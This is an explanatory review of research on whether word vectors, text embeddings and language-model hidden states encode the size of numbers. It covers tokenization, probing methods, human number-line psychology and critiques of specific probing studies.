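# How word embeddings and language models represent the size of numbers

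## How numbers enter a language model and what encoding their size could mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. The training text is full of numbers, such as prices, ages and dates, but nobody labels them with their sizes. The network gets the same kind of feedback on "80" as on "cat", and that feedback doesn't include the fact that 80 is larger than 78. Models still compare prices and add numbers, so their answers must draw on some information related to size.

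Inside a language model, each piece of text being processed has a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers study whether they can tell from the vector for "80" how large 80 is. They began with the word vectors of the 2010s and moved on to the large language models of the 2020s. This work requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the weights set during training). The findings may not hold for the strongest current systems.

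### From numeral to vector

A numeral is a written form of a number, so "80", "eighty" and "8 × 10^1" are different numerals for the same value. The network never receives the value. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, the units the network processes, and replaces each one with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The indices are arbitrary, so a higher index does not mean a larger number.

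Most tokenizers use some variant of byte pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Because the merges depend on frequency and not on numerical value, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, can have a single token for a numeral like 710 but split 711 into several.

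Many developers have since adopted a fixed rule for splitting numbers into tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, whereas Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, has one token per digit. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) studied these two models partly because of this difference. Both conventions are still in use. According to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, and OpenAI's open models follow the same convention as Llama 3.

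Longer numerals need several tokens under either rule, and the direction of grouping then matters. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, whereas a person adding commas would group from the right and write 8,302,080. As a result, 1234 and 12345 begin with the same token, "123", which stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second.

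Inside the network, each token index selects one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. In Llama 3 8B it has 4,096 entries. The entries start out random, and training adjusts them, along with the model's other parameters, to improve its predictions. Any information about size in the embedding of "80" must therefore come from how "80" is used in the training text. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that there can be little evidence to learn from, and ask how often the token 153 would have to appear before a model could tell it from 154. Older word-vector methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce only these fixed vectors, one per word.

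A language model passes token embeddings through a series of layers (32 in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), which repeatedly update the vector at each position with information from earlier positions. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state for "80" can differ between "an age of 80" and "a distance of 80", although both start from the same embedding. Because information flows only from left to right in these models, the hidden state at "830" cannot reflect the "208" and "0" that follow it.

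For this reason researchers usually take the hidden state at a numeral's last token, as Levy and Geva do. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) also uses the last token. Of its 26 test numbers, all but 1000 are single tokens in Llama 3, and none is a single token in Mistral 7B. Llama 3 therefore has an embedding for "80", but Mistral 7B has only embeddings for "8" and "0", so the whole number could first appear in a hidden state.

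### What a vector might carry

The claim that a model represents the size of numbers can have several meanings, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that the vectors encode identity, so one can tell 78 from 80, which is possible even with random vectors. A stronger claim is that they encode order, so one can tell which of two numbers is larger. Order alone does not show that the step from 8 to 78 is 35 times the step from 78 to 80. If the vectors encode approximate magnitude, one can also estimate the sizes of these steps, within some margin of error. If they encode exact value, one can recover 78 and not 77 or 79.

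The usual statistics can obscure the difference between approximate and exact estimates of a number. If a method estimates each integer from 0 to 999 with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 20, its R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for, is above 0.99. Yet when the estimates are rounded to the nearest integer, only about one in fifty is right. A near-perfect R² is therefore good evidence that a method captures approximate magnitude, but almost no evidence that it captures exact values.

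### Four candidate codes

A code here is a rule that turns a number n into a position in vector space. The simplest code is linear in n, so the vector moves from a fixed point along one direction by an amount proportional to n. A logarithmic code uses log n instead. Pairs of numbers with the same ratio, rather than the same difference, are then equally far apart, so large numbers crowd together. Power laws, which use n raised to an exponent β, lie between the two. Cacioli explains that β = 1 gives the linear code and values near 0 approach the logarithmic one.

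A code can also treat each digit separately. Levy and Geva's version places each digit t on a circle at the point [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)], with separate circles for units, tens and hundreds. Periodic features instead place the entire number n at the point [cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)], which repeats each time n grows by T. With T = 10, all numbers that end in the same digit share one point.

The numbers 8, 78 and 80 are enough to pull these codes apart.

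| Code | 78 and 80 | 8 and 78 | Likely misreading of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the value | 2 apart | 70 apart | 77 or 79 |
| Line in log10 | 0.011 apart | 0.989 apart | a nearby number, with misses that grow in proportion to the value |
| One code per digit | differ in both places | same units digit, different tens | 28 or 73 |
| Circle of period 10 | 72 degrees apart | same point | 8, 48 or another number ending in 8 |

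On both the straight line and the logarithmic line, 80 is close to 78 and 8 is far from both. The gap between 8 and 78 is 35 times the gap between 78 and 80 on the straight line and 90 times on the logarithmic one. Comparing pairs with equal differences separates the two more sharply. On the straight line, 8 and 10 are exactly as far apart as 78 and 80, while on the logarithmic line they are nearly nine times as far apart (0.097 against 0.011).

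The errors follow from this if noise shifts every position by about the same amount. On the straight line, the errors are then the same size for all numbers. On the logarithmic line, a shift of 0.01 multiplies the number by about 1.023. That moves 8 by about 0.2, which still rounds to 8, but it moves 80 by about 2 and 800 by about 19.

Digit codes produce different errors from codes that store a number's value. In Levy and Geva's example, the correct answer to a sum is 833. Noise in the value should produce answers like 831 or 834, whereas misreading a single digit produces answers like 633 or 823, which share two digits with 833 but can be far off in size. Levy and Geva also suggest that a digit code might help a network tolerate small errors. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 if the network stores the value, but if it stores each digit separately, a 1% error in a digit is too small to change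 it.

A circle for the units digit is the same as a periodic feature with T = 10, but a circle for the tens digit differs from a feature with period 100. The tens-digit circle puts 70 to 79 on a single point and jumps to the next point at 80, while the feature with period 100 moves 3.6 degrees for every step of one. No single short period can show which of two numbers is larger. On the circle of period 10, for example, 0 and 10 share a point, so 9 is equally close to both. Several periods together can identify a number, with the long ones giving its rough position and the short ones the exact digit.

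A network can use more than one of these codes at once. A vector with 4,096 entries has room for a line along one direction and circles in others, and one proposal, the number helix, combines both. Two studies that disagree about whether the spacing is logarithmic may each be right about different parts of the same vector.

### How researchers look for a code

The most common tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property from another model's vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses f for the original model, which turns an input x into a vector f_l(x) at layer l, and g for the probe, which maps that vector to a property z. The simplest probe for the size of a number is linear regression. It estimates the size as w·h + b, where h is this vector, w holds one weight per entry of h, and b is a constant. The researcher chooses w and b to minimise the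 squared error over a set of training numbers. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the estimate depends only on how far along that direction the vector lies.

A probe's good fit to its training numbers is very weak evidence that a model encodes their size. Cacioli's probe, which had 4,096 weights, fitted its 26 training numbers perfectly at every layer. With so many more weights than data points, a probe can match almost any labels, including the same 26 values in shuffled order.

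A probe is evidence that vectors encode size only if it succeeds on held-out numbers, which it did not see in training. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) shuffled the integers in a range, trained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%, using five different shuffles. For comparison, they ran the same test on random vectors, which only identify each number, so training on some of them doesn't help with the rest. If a probe does well on numbers it never saw, their vectors must follow the same rule as the others, and that rule must be tied to value. Wallace and colleagues also distinguished interpolation from extrapolation. Estimating 300 after training on 299 and 301 is much easier than estimating 2,000 after training on nothing above 500, and only success at the second task shows that the rule extends beyond the training range. They tested order by having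 the probe pick the largest of five numbers, and magnitude by having it estimate a number's value.

Even on held-out data, a probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned to compute rather than what the vectors encode. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe that if a vector loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They propose also training the probe on a control task, in which every word gets a random label that the probe can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. When they probed for parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its slightly higher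 accuracy is much weaker evidence of what the vectors encode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still gives the same formula. Testing on held-out numbers already guards against memorising, because a probe can't memorise a random label for a number that never appeared in training, but the probe could still do arithmetic of its own.

A linear probe can also recover a number's value from a vector that encodes only its digits. Suppose a vector has ten entries for the tens digit and ten for the units digit, with a 1 in the right entry of each group and 0 elsewhere. This vector contains no number line, but linear regression recovers the value exactly, because the value is ten times the tens digit plus the units digit, which is a weighted sum of the entries. Conversely, a linear probe can score poorly even when the vector determines every number exactly.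 If the numbers from 0 to 999 are stored only as three digits, each represented by a point on a circle, the best linear estimate of the value reaches an R² of only about 0.63. A low score may therefore mean only that the probe's form doesn't suit the encoding.

Researchers therefore design their probes around the encoding they expect. Levy and Geva train theirs to output a digit as a point on a circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes probes that predict the remainder when n is divided by T, where n is a single-token number from 0 to 999. It scores them with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is zero at chance level.

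However well a probe fits, two further doubts remain. The probe may be detecting a property that correlates with a numeral's value, such as its length or how often it occurs in text, rather than the value itself. And even if a vector does contain information about value, the model may never use it to produce an answer, which Belinkov treats as a main limitation of probing. Finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a hidden state while the model is running and check whether the output changes as predicted.

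### What psychologists found in people

Many of the hypotheses about models, and some of the measures, come from experiments on people. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is proportional to their magnitude. This is Weber's law, ΔS/S = k, where the constant k, called the Weber fraction, is the smallest relative difference a person can notice. *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex* (Dehaene, 2007) puts the corresponding internal parameter for numbers of dots at about 0.15 to 0.20 in human adults. At a glance, then, people can tell 8 dots from 10, a 25% difference, but not 78 from 80, a 2.6% difference.

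Any educated adult knows that 80 is more than 78. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how people know which of two digits is larger. People might look up the answer in memory, count the steps between the digits, or compare the digits as they would compare two lengths. In the experiment, people answered faster and made fewer errors the further apart the digits were, a pattern called the distance effect. Moyer and Landauer concluded from this that people convert numerals into something like physical magnitudes and compare those. *Zero as a semantic boundary* (2026) describes the effect as robust across many later studies.

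The reaction times roughly follow an equation that Welford had proposed for physical stimuli, RT = a + k·log(L/(L − S)), where L is the larger number, S the smaller, and a and k are constants. The ratio inside the logarithm is 1.1 for 8 and 78, 5 for 8 and 10, and 40 for 78 and 80. So the equation also predicts a size effect, meaning that people are slower with larger numbers when the difference between the two is the same.

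The usual explanation is a mental number line with logarithmic spacing. In Dehaene's formulation, each encounter with a number n produces a position drawn from a normal distribution with mean log n and a fixed standard deviation w. A rival version, with evenly spaced numbers and a standard deviation of w times n, fits almost as well. If w is 0.15, the numbers 78 and 80 are separated by 0.12 standard deviations of the difference in both versions, and 8 and 10 by 1.05 in the logarithmic version and 1.04 in the linear one, so the two are very hard to distinguish from behaviour. Dehaene (2003), in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, turned instead to recordings from the brains of two monkeys comparing sets of dots. The response curves of individual neurons became symmetrical and equally wide when plotted on a logarithmic axis. This favours logarithmic spacing, although the numbers ranged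 only from 1 to 5 and a power law fitted only slightly worse.

A simulation by Zorzi and Butterworth (1999), in *A Computational Model of Number Comparison*, gives further evidence that a logarithmic code may not be necessary. They coded each number from 1 to 9 by switching on that many units, and let two response units compete. The simulated reaction times showed both the distance effect and the size effect, and the Welford equation accounted for 88.3% of their variance. Since each step in the code added exactly one unit, the compression came from the decision process.

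In their code, how close two numbers appear depends on how distance is measured. The cosine similarity is 0.71 between 1 and 2 and 0.94 between 8 and 9, which makes larger numbers look closer together, but the straight-line distance is 1 for both pairs.

People can also treat a two-digit number as a whole or as two digits. Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, had 35 French volunteers decide whether numbers from 11 to 99 were larger or smaller than 55. The units digit affected reaction times even for numbers like 78, where the tens digit is enough to decide. This is evidence against the idea that people compare the tens first and look at the units only if the tens are equal. Reaction times closely followed the logarithm of the distance from 55, but they jumped by 84 milliseconds between 49 and 50, against an average of 13 for neighbouring steps. The experimenters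 leaned towards the view that people compare whole magnitudes, but granted that a model in which people compare tens and units simultaneously could also explain the results.

The human number line also varies between tasks. In *Log or linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) asked 33 adults and children from the Mundurucu, an Amazonian group with little formal schooling, to place numbers on a line between one dot and ten dots. The participants put about 3 or 4 in the middle, as on a logarithmic scale. American adults spaced number words evenly, but they placed larger numbers closer together when the numbers were presented as sequences of tones or sets of 10 to 100 dots.

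Some psychologists doubt that the distance effect for numerals involves a number line. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, propose instead that people associate each numeral more or less strongly with the categories "small" and "large", and answer quickly when two numerals differ a lot in those associations. In everyday use, the associations track the values so closely that both accounts predict the same reaction times. Language models learn from text that reflects this everyday use, so a direction in their vectors that runs from small numbers to large ones could likewise represent either the numbers' values or their associations with "small" and "large".

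## Reading number size from word vectors and text embeddings

Word2vec and GloVe build a word's vector entirely from the words that appear near it. The first sign that such vectors could encode the size of numbers predates both methods. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, counted how often each of about 60,000 words occurred in each of about 30,000 passages, mostly from an encyclopedia, and compressed the counts to about 300 numbers per word. They then looked for the few dimensions that best reproduced the distances between the vectors for the digits 1 to 9. The digits fell in numerical order along the strongest dimension, with nearly logarithmic spacing. Landauer and Dumais suggested that people's own logarithmic number line might simply reflect how digits occur in language.

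### Why word counts can put numbers in order

Numbers of very different sizes occur next to different words. In *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019) looked at the word right after each number in a million sentences from Wikipedia and news text. "July" and "percent" were typical of the numbers 1 to 10, since days of the month stop at 31 and percentages usually stop at 100. "Election" was typical of numbers above 500, many of which are years, and "ZIP" was typical of numbers above 10,000.

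These contexts can separate 5 from 50,000, but they don't explain how a vector could separate 5 from 6. That requires numbers close in value to be better substitutes for each other than distant ones. Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, tested this with word2vec-style vectors for "two" to "twenty", trained on 2.8 billion words of English. Over the 171 pairs, the distance between two vectors correlated at 0.76 with the difference between the two numbers. Phrases like "two or three" could have produced this correlation, so they counted how often each pair appeared in the same sentence. Controlling for that count lowered the correlation only to 0.74, so most of the order comes from contexts that the number words share, not from number words appearing together.

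A direction in the vectors that tracked only word frequency would look a lot like a number line, because small number words are much more common than large ones. In Rinaldi and Marelli's data, the logarithm of a number word's frequency had a correlation of −0.90 with its value. When they predicted the ratio between two numbers, the frequencies of the two words alone accounted for 77% of the variance, and adding measures from the vectors raised this to 85%.

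Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out mathematically how co-occurrence can produce an ordered line. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear in the same stretch of text, and P_i the overall probability of word i. Word2vec and similar methods approximately learn the strongest patterns (the leading eigenvectors) in a table with the entries

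M_ij ≈ log[P_ij / (P_i P_j)],

which are positive when two words appear together more often than chance. Now suppose that each word has a position x on a line, and that M_ij depends only on the distance between the two positions, falling off as exp(−distance/σ). Karkada and colleagues prove that the components of the word vectors are then sine and cosine waves in x. A wave of frequency k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so slow waves dominate. The slowest one rises over most of the line, which already gives a rough order. The faster waves add detail, and a linear probe can combine them to estimate x more precisely.

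They confirmed these predictions for months, historical years and places, but mention number lines only as an example. It is less clear whether numbers meet the assumption that co-occurrence depends on difference. If it depended on the ratio of two numbers instead, the same derivation would apply with x = log n, and the line would be logarithmic. A period of 10 also has no special role in the smooth model, although word vectors for numbers do contain periodic features.

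Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month entries from a table of word co-occurrences in Wikipedia, and the vectors computed from it still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" occur more with some months than with others, which was enough to recover the order. Words like "percent" and "census" could do the same for numbers, even if number words never appeared together.

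### Nearest neighbours and the match between "3" and "three"

Naik and colleagues then tested how precise the resulting order is. Each test checks whether a number's vector is closer, by cosine similarity, to the right partner than to a wrong one. For magnitude, the right partner is the nearest number in value. For what they call numeration, it is the same number written as a word. They made three versions of each test, which differ in how close the wrong partner is, and ran them on 11 published sets of vectors from GloVe, word2vec's skip-gram method and FastText, which also uses pieces of a word's spelling.

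| Wrong partner | Is 3 closer to 4? | Accuracy | Is 3 closer to "three"? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other candidate | than to any other number | 3–18% | than to any other number word | 0–2% |
| The next closest in value | than to 5 | 52–63% | than to "four" | 48–59% |
| The farthest in value | than to 1,000,000 | 82–96% | than to "billion" | 10–89% |

Random vectors score about 0.04% on the hardest magnitude test and about 50% on the other two. All 11 sets therefore encode rough magnitude. The best GloVe vectors give the right neighbour hundreds of times more often than chance, but still less than one time in five. Naik and colleagues also estimated the values of held-out numbers from those of their nearest neighbours in vector space. R² ranged from 0.41 to 0.83, which again suggests that the vectors order numbers roughly by size.

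The vectors did much worse at matching numerals with number words. Only GloVe beat chance, and only when the wrong answer was the number word farthest in value from the numeral. Even on that test, one GloVe version scored 10%, so it usually placed a numeral closer to a word like "billion" than to its own name. Phrases like "3 billion" may explain this, since word vectors reflect how words are used, and "3" and "three" are used differently.

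Naik and colleagues found no significant difference between methods retrained on 56 million sentences that all contained numbers and the same methods retrained on 56 million sentences chosen without that condition.

Cosine similarity tests can miss size information that number vectors contain. Cosine similarity uses every entry in the vectors, so it also reflects other properties, such as whether a number is round, a common year, or a typical price. The vector for 80 may be closer to the vector for 90 than to the vector for 81 even if one direction encodes size, because these other properties outweigh it. A probe can test for such a direction.

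### Probes for order, value and sums

Wallace and colleagues turned to probes after studying NAQANet, a question-answering model. It scored 89 out of 100 on questions about which of two quantities was larger, compared with 49 on all questions, although it had no component for magnitude. Its inputs were GloVe vectors and the output of a small network that reads a word character by character, so the researchers suspected that these inputs already contained information about number size.

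Three tasks tested several kinds of vectors on held-out integers. The first is to pick the largest of five numbers that lie close together. In the range from 0 to 9999, they typically differ by only 10 or so, so a rough sense of size helps little. The second task, decoding, is to estimate a number's value from its vector. In the third, the probe gets the vectors of two numbers and estimates their sum, without ever being told either number's value.

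The tests covered word2vec, GloVe and two early language models: ELMo, which reads characters, and BERT, which splits rarer words into pieces. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Vectors | Largest of five, 0–99 | Largest of five, 0–9999 | Decoding error, 0–999 | Decoding error, 0–9999 | Addition error, 0–9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
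| Random | 16% | 21% | 293 | 2,883 | 4,389 |
| Untrained character network | 97% | 84% | 9.7 | 44 | 69 |
| The value itself (log scale) | 99% | 68% | 11 | 276 | 654 |
| word2vec | 90% | 71% | 19 | 333 | 210 |
| GloVe | 90% | 72% | 14 | 174 | 180 |
| ELMo | 98% | 76% | 13 | 62 | 46 |
| BERT | 95% | 52% | 29 | 432 | 455 |
| Character network trained on the task | 97% | 88% | 4.9 | 12 | 15 |

With random vectors, the probe did no better than chance at picking the largest number, and its decoding errors were about as large as if it had always guessed the middle of the range. The other vectors' better scores must therefore come from a pattern in the vectors, not from the probe alone.

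The untrained character network shows that this pattern can arise without learning from text. Its weights were random, yet it beat ELMo on decoding in the two larger ranges. A random network's output still preserves which digits a numeral contains and roughly where they stand, and the probe can learn from its training numbers how much each digit contributes to the number's value. Wallace and colleagues found that such networks did much better when short numerals were padded on the left, so that the units digit of "11" lines up with that of "110". ELMo's high scores are therefore weak evidence that it learned anything about size from text.

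This explanation doesn't apply to word2vec and GloVe, because they treat each numeral as an arbitrary symbol and have no access to its digits. Their lower scores are therefore better evidence of learning from text. Neither baseline rules out word frequency as a source, though. Frequency alone could probably let a probe estimate size roughly, but it's hard to see how it would bring the error down to 14 on numbers up to 999.

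If the errors are roughly normal, an error of 14 means that only about one estimate in 35 would round to the right integer.

BERT did worst of the pre-trained models. It picked the largest of five numbers between 0 and 9999 only 52% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance but below the untrained network's score. Wallace and colleagues suspect the cause is how BERT splits words, since two numbers close in value can be split into quite different pieces.

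The tasks were not trivial even when the probe received the value itself as input. Raw values worked poorly for large ranges, and the table gives the results for the base-10 logarithm, which did better. Even with the logarithm, the decoding error up to 9999 was larger than with GloVe. Wallace and colleagues tried rescaling the values and changing the size of the network, but neither helped. The input already held exactly the right information in one number, so the failure lay in the probe and its training. A probe can score poorly on a language model's vectors for the same reason.

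Most of these results used a three-layer probe. A linear probe had errors of 29 for word2vec, 23 for GloVe, 22 for ELMo and 64 for BERT on numbers from 0 to 999, compared with 275 for random vectors. So a single direction captures much of the magnitude in this range, though with some loss of precision.

The ranking changed for numbers written as words, from "zero" to "ninety-nine". Accuracy at picking the largest of five numbers was 91% for Word2vec, 90% for GloVe, 82% for ELMo and 66% for BERT. Their decoding errors were 3.9, 4.8, 7.3 and 13.6, respectively. This fits the idea that ELMo's advantage on numerals came from reading digits, since the letters of "seventy-five" indicate its size much less directly than the digits of "75" do.

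The probes were inaccurate outside their training range. Wallace and colleagues trained decoding probes on 80% of the integers from −500 to 500 and tested them on numbers from −2000 to 2000. Above 500, the estimates from word2vec fell as the true numbers rose, and those from BERT stayed near the top of the training range. They also trained probes to pick the largest number, using numbers from 0 to 150. On numbers from 151 to 160, the probes using word vectors did no better than chance, scoring 14% with word2vec and 19% with GloVe. The scores were 65% with ELMo and 80% with the untrained character network.

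There are at least two possible reasons why decoding fails beyond 500. Neural networks often extrapolate badly, whatever their input, and the character networks trained on the decoding task itself also failed beyond 500. The vectors may also represent size differently for larger numbers, because a number like 1990 occurs mostly as a year and so appears near different words than 199 does. Either way, good decoding from −500 to 500 is no evidence that the vectors represent size in the same way up to 2000.

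### From words to whole sentences

Text embedding models produce one vector for a whole sentence or document. Developers train them to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and search systems use them to find the passages that best match a question. Some are encoders in the BERT family with at most a few hundred million parameters, and others are adapted from large language models, typically with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

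Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether text embeddings preserve numbers well enough for search. Their data set, EmbedNum-1K, has 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the right answer gives a ratio of 220 and the wrong one gives 180. A model is correct if the question's vector has a higher cosine similarity with the right answer's vector than with the wrong answer's.

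Across 13 models and 18 number formats, average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and encoders 51%. Accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and was at chance for four-digit integers. Results by question type, in the version that Deng and colleagues published in 2026, suggest a bias that the average does not show. Eleven of the 13 models did better on "above" questions than on "below" questions, and one, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 67% on "above" questions and 35% on "below" questions. One would expect this pattern from a model that tends to prefer the larger number for both types of question.

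But the task requires more than encoding magnitude. The numbers 180 and 220 are equally far from 200, so a model whose similarity scores perfectly followed numerical distance would score them equally. The model must also represent "above 200" as a condition that 220 meets. *TabEmbed* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, whose similarity scores often had little or no correlation with whether a value met a condition like "Revenue greater than 500". A model trained specifically on tables did substantially better, so using a single vector does not make this weakness inevitable.

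Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, avoided the problem of conditions by comparing measurements directly, for instance by checking whether "2 meters" is closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". Across 24 models, the similarities ranked 68% of such pairs correctly, against 50% by chance, and the best model reached 75%. Spelling explains many of the errors. For example, two of the most downloaded models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The models also matched numerals poorly with number words, as Naik and colleagues had found for word vectors seven years earlier.

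A linear probe can help show whether size is missing from these vectors or is present but not revealed by cosine similarity. Deng and colleagues trained one on 70% of their answer sentences to recover the number in each, and tested it on the rest. They report higher scores for encoders than for models built on large language models, the reverse of the retrieval results, and conclude that a number that is easy to decode is not necessarily useful in practice.

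Their figures don't support the first half of this. The scores are adjusted R² values, which should never exceed 1, but all 13 do, from 1.01 to 4.98. The formula is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − p − 1),

where N is the number of test items and p the number of entries in the vector. If p is larger than N, the last denominator is negative. The result then lies above 1, and for a given p, a higher value means a worse fit. The reported values make sense if N was 300, or 30% of 1,000 answers. In that case the highest score, 4.98 for the encoder MiniLM-L6, corresponds to an ordinary R² of about −0.13, which is worse than always guessing the average. The score of 1.01 that several of the larger models received corresponds to an R² between 0.81 and 0.94. On this reading, the models built on large language models were on average also the easier ones to probe, and the conflict with retrieval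 disappears.

Their conclusion about probe scores still holds, for a different reason. Several models had an R² above 0.8, so a probe could recover the approximate number from their vectors, yet the same models answered only about 52% of the questions with ordinary integers correctly. A probe learns which parts of a vector to use, whereas cosine similarity uses the whole vector, most of which reflects the topic in a sentence about shareholdings. When Deng and colleagues changed only the number in such a sentence, from one integer to the next, the similarity stayed close to 1. Reducing the questions and answers to bare numbers generally improved accuracy.

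*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear models recovered numbers from several major providers' embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95. However, the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, explained less than 40% of the variance.

Opitz and Michail are more pessimistic. They trained a linear probe to predict the distance between two measurements, but it barely improved on cosine similarity, ranking 68.4% of pairs correctly instead of 66.9% on held-out data. They conclude that poor weighting of the vector entries is not the main problem. However, their probe took the absolute difference between the two vectors in each entry before weighting and adding them up. If size lies along a direction that involves many entries, a probe has to add signed differences so that unrelated variation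 can cancel out. Absolute differences cannot cancel, so the probe could have missed a number line that a regression on the vectors themselves would find.

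## Reading number size from the hidden states of language models

Llama 2 and Mistral 7B split every numeral into digits, so any vector that reflects the size of a multi-digit number must arise in the models' layers. In *Language Models Know the Value of Numbers*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) looked for such vectors in Llama 2 7B and 13B and in Mistral 7B.

### Probing numbers of up to ten digits

They wrote 9,000 addition questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", with 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. Both numbers in a question had the same length. They trained probes on the hidden states from 80% of the questions and tested them on a separate 10%. Since only 90 two-digit numbers exist, the training questions probably included all of them, but most of the test numbers with four or more digits were new.

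The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

Σ (log₂ x − W·h − c)² + λ‖W‖²,

where h is the hidden state, x the number, W the probe's weights and c a constant. The sum runs over the training questions. The penalty, with λ = 0.1, makes it harder for the probe to fit accidental patterns in the thousands of entries of h. Zhu and colleagues chose log₂ x as the target because their numbers run from 10 to almost 10 billion, and a regression on the values themselves can go badly wrong over such a wide range.

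They estimated a and b from the hidden state at each number's last digit, and the model's own answer from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of the answer. All three estimates correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer, though slightly less so in the late layers.

A strong correlation is easy to get on this range, though, because a probe that detected only the number of digits and guessed the average logarithm for that length would reach an R² of about 0.99. The first layer of Llama 2 7B seems to provide little more than the number of digits, since the estimates from it formed nearly flat bands, one for each length. By layer 10 of 32, the estimates were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisier again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model starts with a rough estimate from the number of tokens and refines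 it in later layers.

A control test gives better evidence that the probes detect more than length. For each question, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number with as many digits as a and b and trained a probe to estimate it. This number did not appear in the question, so the probe could use only its length. Probes for a and b had consistently smaller errors. At positions before b, probes for b did about as badly as probes for the random number, as expected for a model that reads from left to right.

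The estimates were still imprecise, and at every layer fewer than half fell within 1% of the true value. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did no better, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoding is linear or nearly so. This is fairly weak evidence, because a nonlinear probe can miss a pattern that exists. The one Wallace and colleagues trained made large errors even when its input was the exact logarithm. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, attribute the low accuracy to the form of the probe, since one built around sine waves recovered exact integers from the embeddings of several other models. But they studied only single-token numbers from 0 to 999, so their result doesn't show how precisely Llama 2 encodes a number spread over ten tokens.

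### Linearly readable is not the same as evenly spaced

Zhu and colleagues published their paper in 2025 under a new title, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. "Linearly" means that the probe computes its estimate as a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state. The probe estimates the logarithm of the number, so 10 is as far from 20 along the probe's direction as 500 is from 1,000. The result is therefore not evidence that the model spaces numbers evenly.

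This result is not much evidence for logarithmic spacing either, because Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm for numerical stability, not because it fitted better than other scales. The same hidden state could also have a direction that tracks the number x itself. The two scales are hard to tell apart over short ranges. For the numbers from 100 to 999, a straight line in x accounts for about 93% of the variation in log x.

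In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA 3.1-8B sequences of numbers between 0 and 999 and trained linear probes to recover the actual value of the last number from its hidden state. R² was close to 1 in the early layers and declined after layer 8.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The test sequences were new to the probe, but most of the numbers in them probably weren't, since it had trained on 4,500 sequences and only 1,000 different numbers were possible. Each number is a single token in Llama 3.1, so a probe with 4,096 weights could have learned a separate value for every token. The decline in later layers is also hard to interpret, because the probe had barely more training examples than weights and no penalty on large weights. For normally distributed vectors, a probe fitted this way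 has on average about eleven times the squared error of the best linear probe on new data, so a small loss of information can look like a large one.

Their probes for the difference between successive numbers are more informative. In a sequence from 403 to 405, the difference of 2 appears nowhere in the text. From about layer 7, a linear probe could recover the difference between a number and the one before it from the hidden state at the second number, with an R² above 0.8. Probes for the same difference at a much later position failed completely. The model must therefore have combined information about both numbers at the second number, which a separate value for each token can't explain.

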